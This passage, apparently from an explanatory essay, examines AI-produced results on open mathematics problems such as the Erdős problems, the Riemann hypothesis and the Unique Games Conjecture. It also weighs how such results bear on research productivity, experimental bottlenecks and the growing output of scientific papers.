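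Both predictions were partly correct. The model made no reported progress on more than 90% of the problems, as we would expect if most remaining problems are hard for any researcher. But a single release included results on several hundred problems that mathematicians had left open. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the 4,000 attempts cost $400,000 to $4 million in total, or about $1,000 to $11,000 for each problem with a result. Even the higher figure is at most a month or two of a mathematician's salary.

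### Neglected problems and famous ones

A high success rate means little if nobody had tried the problems before. In *FrontierMath*, a set of open problems for testing AI, Epoch AI questioned how significant the first problems solved were and how hard people had worked on them.

The doubt applies most to Erdős's problems. He posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, some important and others obscure. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023. In DeepMind's January attempt, the AI system Gemini solved four of the problems Bloom had listed as open and found forgotten solutions to nine others in old papers. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used AI to solve Problem 333. Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977.

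These cases lacked only a reader who knew where to look in the literature. They are good evidence that the literature has become too large for any one person to read, which is part of the burden of knowledge.

Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make each problem sound easier than it was. People may also give up early on a problem they hear everyone else has failed to solve, although one model's behaviour is weak evidence about people.

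AI has also brought amateurs back to this area of mathematics, where the forager model predicts they should nearly disappear. Bloom was surprised that hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models produced most of the new results in early 2026. Price, who left university without finishing, and Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, are co-authors of a paper that solved Problem 1196. AI spared Price much of the training needed to find a proof, but checking it still required someone with that training. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets, and Barreto helps him find people who can.

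Neglect of the problems can't explain many of the October results. In *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) recognised several problems in percolation theory (the study of how liquids and other things spread through random networks) that he had worked hard on and failed to solve in the 1990s and early 2000s.

The release also included proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as most important. If all 500 were among the 4,000, the model solved 18 per cent of the important problems and 8 per cent of the rest. We would expect the reverse if it had mainly solved questions that nobody cared about. However, OpenAI may have spent more on famous problems, as Leech and colleagues believe it did in at least one case.

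Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases, so the model did not succeed mainly through brute force.

Outsiders can't examine the selection closely. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complained that OpenAI had explained neither its procedure nor its failure rate. The figure of 4,000 attempts addresses the complaint about the failure rate, but OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

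### Known methods and new constructions

If a proof combines methods that specialists in different fields already had, the obstacle was probably that no specialist knew them all. Wider reading alone would not have been enough for a proof that needed an entirely new construction. Mathematicians' accounts of four major results contain examples of both kinds of obstacle.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The proof used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem. Most experts had believed the conjecture, so they had less reason to look for a counterexample.

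One of the October papers takes a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Under the hypothesis, certain zeros of a particular function all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Mathematicians had previously excluded these zeros only from a sliver at the edges, and the new proof excludes them from a quarter of the strip. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper introduces a new sieve, a technique for filtering whole numbers, but presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

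The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was much less familiar. This conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, beating the standard approximation even slightly is as difficult as solving the hardest problems in a large class. Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. Her husband, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse*. She wrote that the proof uses a completely new code, a way of writing information so that a quick test can detect errors. The code has a strange recursive construction and differs from the two familiar candidates she named. She still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code.

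On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof combines new ideas with the strategy Stepanov used to prove a similar statement in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's argument depends on multiplicity, meaning that an equation can have the same root several times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent.

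Alpöge says he steered the work towards a simplified setting that joined two quite different ideas, one of which was itself new. Claude then proposed imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is a known operation that turns one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. The chain is surprisingly long, with √X lifts when the argument deals with primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million.

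Alpöge's experience also fits the burden-of-knowledge explanation. He had planned since his student days to attempt the hypothesis decades later, and had tried to learn every tool that might help, but the proof relied on a subject he says he has little mastery of. Claude supplied that expertise. He dates the first steps to 6 October, so the work took about six weeks.

Three of the four proofs rely heavily on existing methods, but at least three also needed something new. The four celebrated results are not a representative sample of the several hundred. Aaronson wrote the day after the October release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs.

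### Proofs that people have yet to understand

Computer checks have settled whether the Riemann hypothesis is true without explaining why. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four separate checks, and all finished without an error. He is also writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The second draft is 265 pages long and still takes thirteen of the argument's steps as given.

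In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) argues that a proof could once exist only if its author understood it, and that this is no longer true. He borrows an analogy in which Alpöge took a book containing the proof off a library shelf, though he later agreed that this wording gives Alpöge too little credit. He concludes that the work on RH can begin now that mathematicians have the book and can try to read it.

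People who want to build on such results themselves have much more to learn. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help because its key claims were scattered across the text. AI could therefore add to the burden of knowledge faster than any earlier generation of researchers did.

AI could also reduce the burden of training researchers. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and solves Erdős problems in his spare time, says the proofs he writes after studying an AI system's version are simpler and more general. But students may still be unable to follow a shorter computer proof.

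Solving hard problems also may not raise productivity soon. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some to emerge once mathematicians understood the ideas. One result broke a speed barrier from the 1960s for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout engineering. By the formula he gives, the saving on a trillion numbers would be less than one part in a trillion. An advance of that kind would not show up in total factor productivity (TFP).

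### Why the burst could be a one-time harvest

Open problems accumulate for decades, and an AI model can work through the whole stock at once. Suppose mathematicians pose 200 new problems a year that are as hard as OpenAI's 4,000. A model with the same 9.3 per cent success rate would get results on about 19 of them each year, compared with 372 from the accumulated stock. The number would fall by 95 per cent even though the model had become no worse. Running it again on the problems it failed to solve might produce a few more results.

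When Bloom built his website, he hoped modern methods would clear up the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". As researchers clear the list, the remaining problems are harder on average, so the success rate can fall even as researchers improve. The low-hanging fruit explanation describes the same process over a longer period.

In the idea production function, an inexpensive AI system that does research with broad knowledge of the literature acts like a sudden increase in research effort. If β is above zero, that increase speeds up progress only temporarily.

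Solving one problem can also make others easier. Within days of the May result about distances, mathematicians used related techniques on other questions. Bloom and three colleagues used them to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about the sums and products of sets of numbers. In the October release, four other papers cite the one on the Riemann strip. The proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other results from the same release. These cases support the recombination theory, in which each discovery becomes an ingredient for the next.

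*OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) describes three results that OpenAI announced on 26 October, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had used to estimate how long certain hard problems must take to solve. The Riemann hypothesis followed less than four weeks later. Major results were therefore still arriving in late November, but a few weeks are far too short to show whether this will last, particularly while the models are improving.

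These results weaken the low-hanging fruit explanation but do not refute it. Mathematicians may well have solved most of the problems that were easy for people, but AI systems, which have different abilities, were able to solve hundreds of the rest. Past human output is therefore a poor guide to how many solvable problems remain, although it may still show how progress slows once a given kind of researcher has worked through the problems it can solve.

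### When ideas have to wait for experiments

In most sciences, researchers still have to test ideas with experiments. Mihai Codreanu, an economist at Google, and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech studied what this means for scientists who use AI. They surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain and analysed 15 million Gemini conversations and 2,690 specialised AI models.

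Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44 per cent of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint, with the share closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

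The scientists estimated that AI saved them about seven hours a week, but 46 per cent of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the output. A mathematician can test a proof against formal rules, whereas a biologist may have to make a protein and test it in a living system. In such fields, Gamble points out, checking the model's answer requires doing the experiment.

A longer list of ideas leads to more discoveries only if scientists can pick better ones to test. Suppose a laboratory can run ten experiments a year and used to think of twelve ideas. If AI doubles the ideas to 24, the laboratory still runs ten experiments, and its backlog grows by fourteen ideas a year instead of two. Codreanu thinks AI could help scientists choose by scoring ideas for feasibility, novelty and expected value. His team did not measure how good the untested hypotheses were, although he suspects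 that many are worth considering.

More automated laboratories would relieve the shortage directly, but they are expensive. James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, says machines can so far run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate.

The researchers recruited scientists for the survey through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. A backlog can also grow because a laboratory lost funding or staff. Still, the backlog that scientists report in laboratory checking is consistent with the results in mathematics, where AI has produced hundreds of discoveries on problems whose answers a computer can check.

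A shortage of experiments is a different obstacle from a shortage of easy discoveries or the long training researchers need. An AI system that had read every biology paper would still have to wait for cells to grow. AI may therefore do less for biology than for mathematics, even if the burden of knowledge is heavier in biology.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat AI as a tool for searching through combinations, with human judgement still needed. In their analysis, AI's value depends on the field and the stage of research. Biology has plenty of data to search, while physics has few unexplained anomalies to work from. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is a powerful aid to design, but AI's help in choosing questions is subtler.

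### More papers and more progress

The heads of the leading AI companies expect far larger gains than scientists have reported so far. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) collects their forecasts. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicts a golden era of discovery within ten years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10.

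Seven hours is about a seventh of the 49-hour week that American professors reported in the survey by Myers, Tham and colleagues. If scientists spent all the saved time on more of the same work, they would get through about 14 per cent more, far short of ten times as much. Amodei's forecast concerns future systems, so today's savings can't refute it. But a tenfold speed-up would also require faster experiments and clinical trials, or better ideas that make most of them unnecessary.

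Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that faster research may not bring faster progress. According to the summary of their 2025 essay in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, the number of papers has grown by orders of magnitude over the past century, while measures of breakthroughs, disruption and recognition have flattened. They call this a production-progress gap. AI would widen the gap by producing papers faster without removing whatever holds discovery back.

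In the largest study of the question, published in *Nature* in 2026, Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Across science, AI use was associated with a 4.63 per cent smaller range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. AI users moved towards subjects that already had the most data.

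AI probably did not cause the whole threefold difference, because productive scientists may also be quicker to adopt new tools. Kusumegi and colleagues examined 2.1 million preprints and found much smaller increases in output, between 24 and 89 per cent depending on the field and the author's background. They also found that manuscripts with complex writing used to be better than others but now tend to be weaker.

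The narrowing is small, and it does not show that scientists made fewer discoveries. A field may deserve extra attention because it has good data. But crowding is a problem if researchers duplicate one another's work, which would lower λ. It also resembles the narrowing that Lu and colleagues found within computer science. In Codreanu's survey, most scientists said AI had made their field's research broader and more ambitious, yet about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work.

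Kapoor and Narayanan's case is stronger for the laboratory sciences than for mathematics. Their historical evidence is uneven, since most of the measured fall in disruption disappears after correction. The October release added answers to famous questions as well as 722 manuscripts. Their argument applies much better to the growing queue of untested hypotheses, because a laboratory can't turn extra ideas into findings without extra experiments.

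AI systems may also narrow research by making the same mistakes as one another. In 2025, Song and colleagues tested leading models from four companies on chemistry and physics and found that the errors of any two had a correlation above 0.8, which they attributed to overlapping training data. A chemist who checks one company's model against another's may therefore get the same wrong answer from both.
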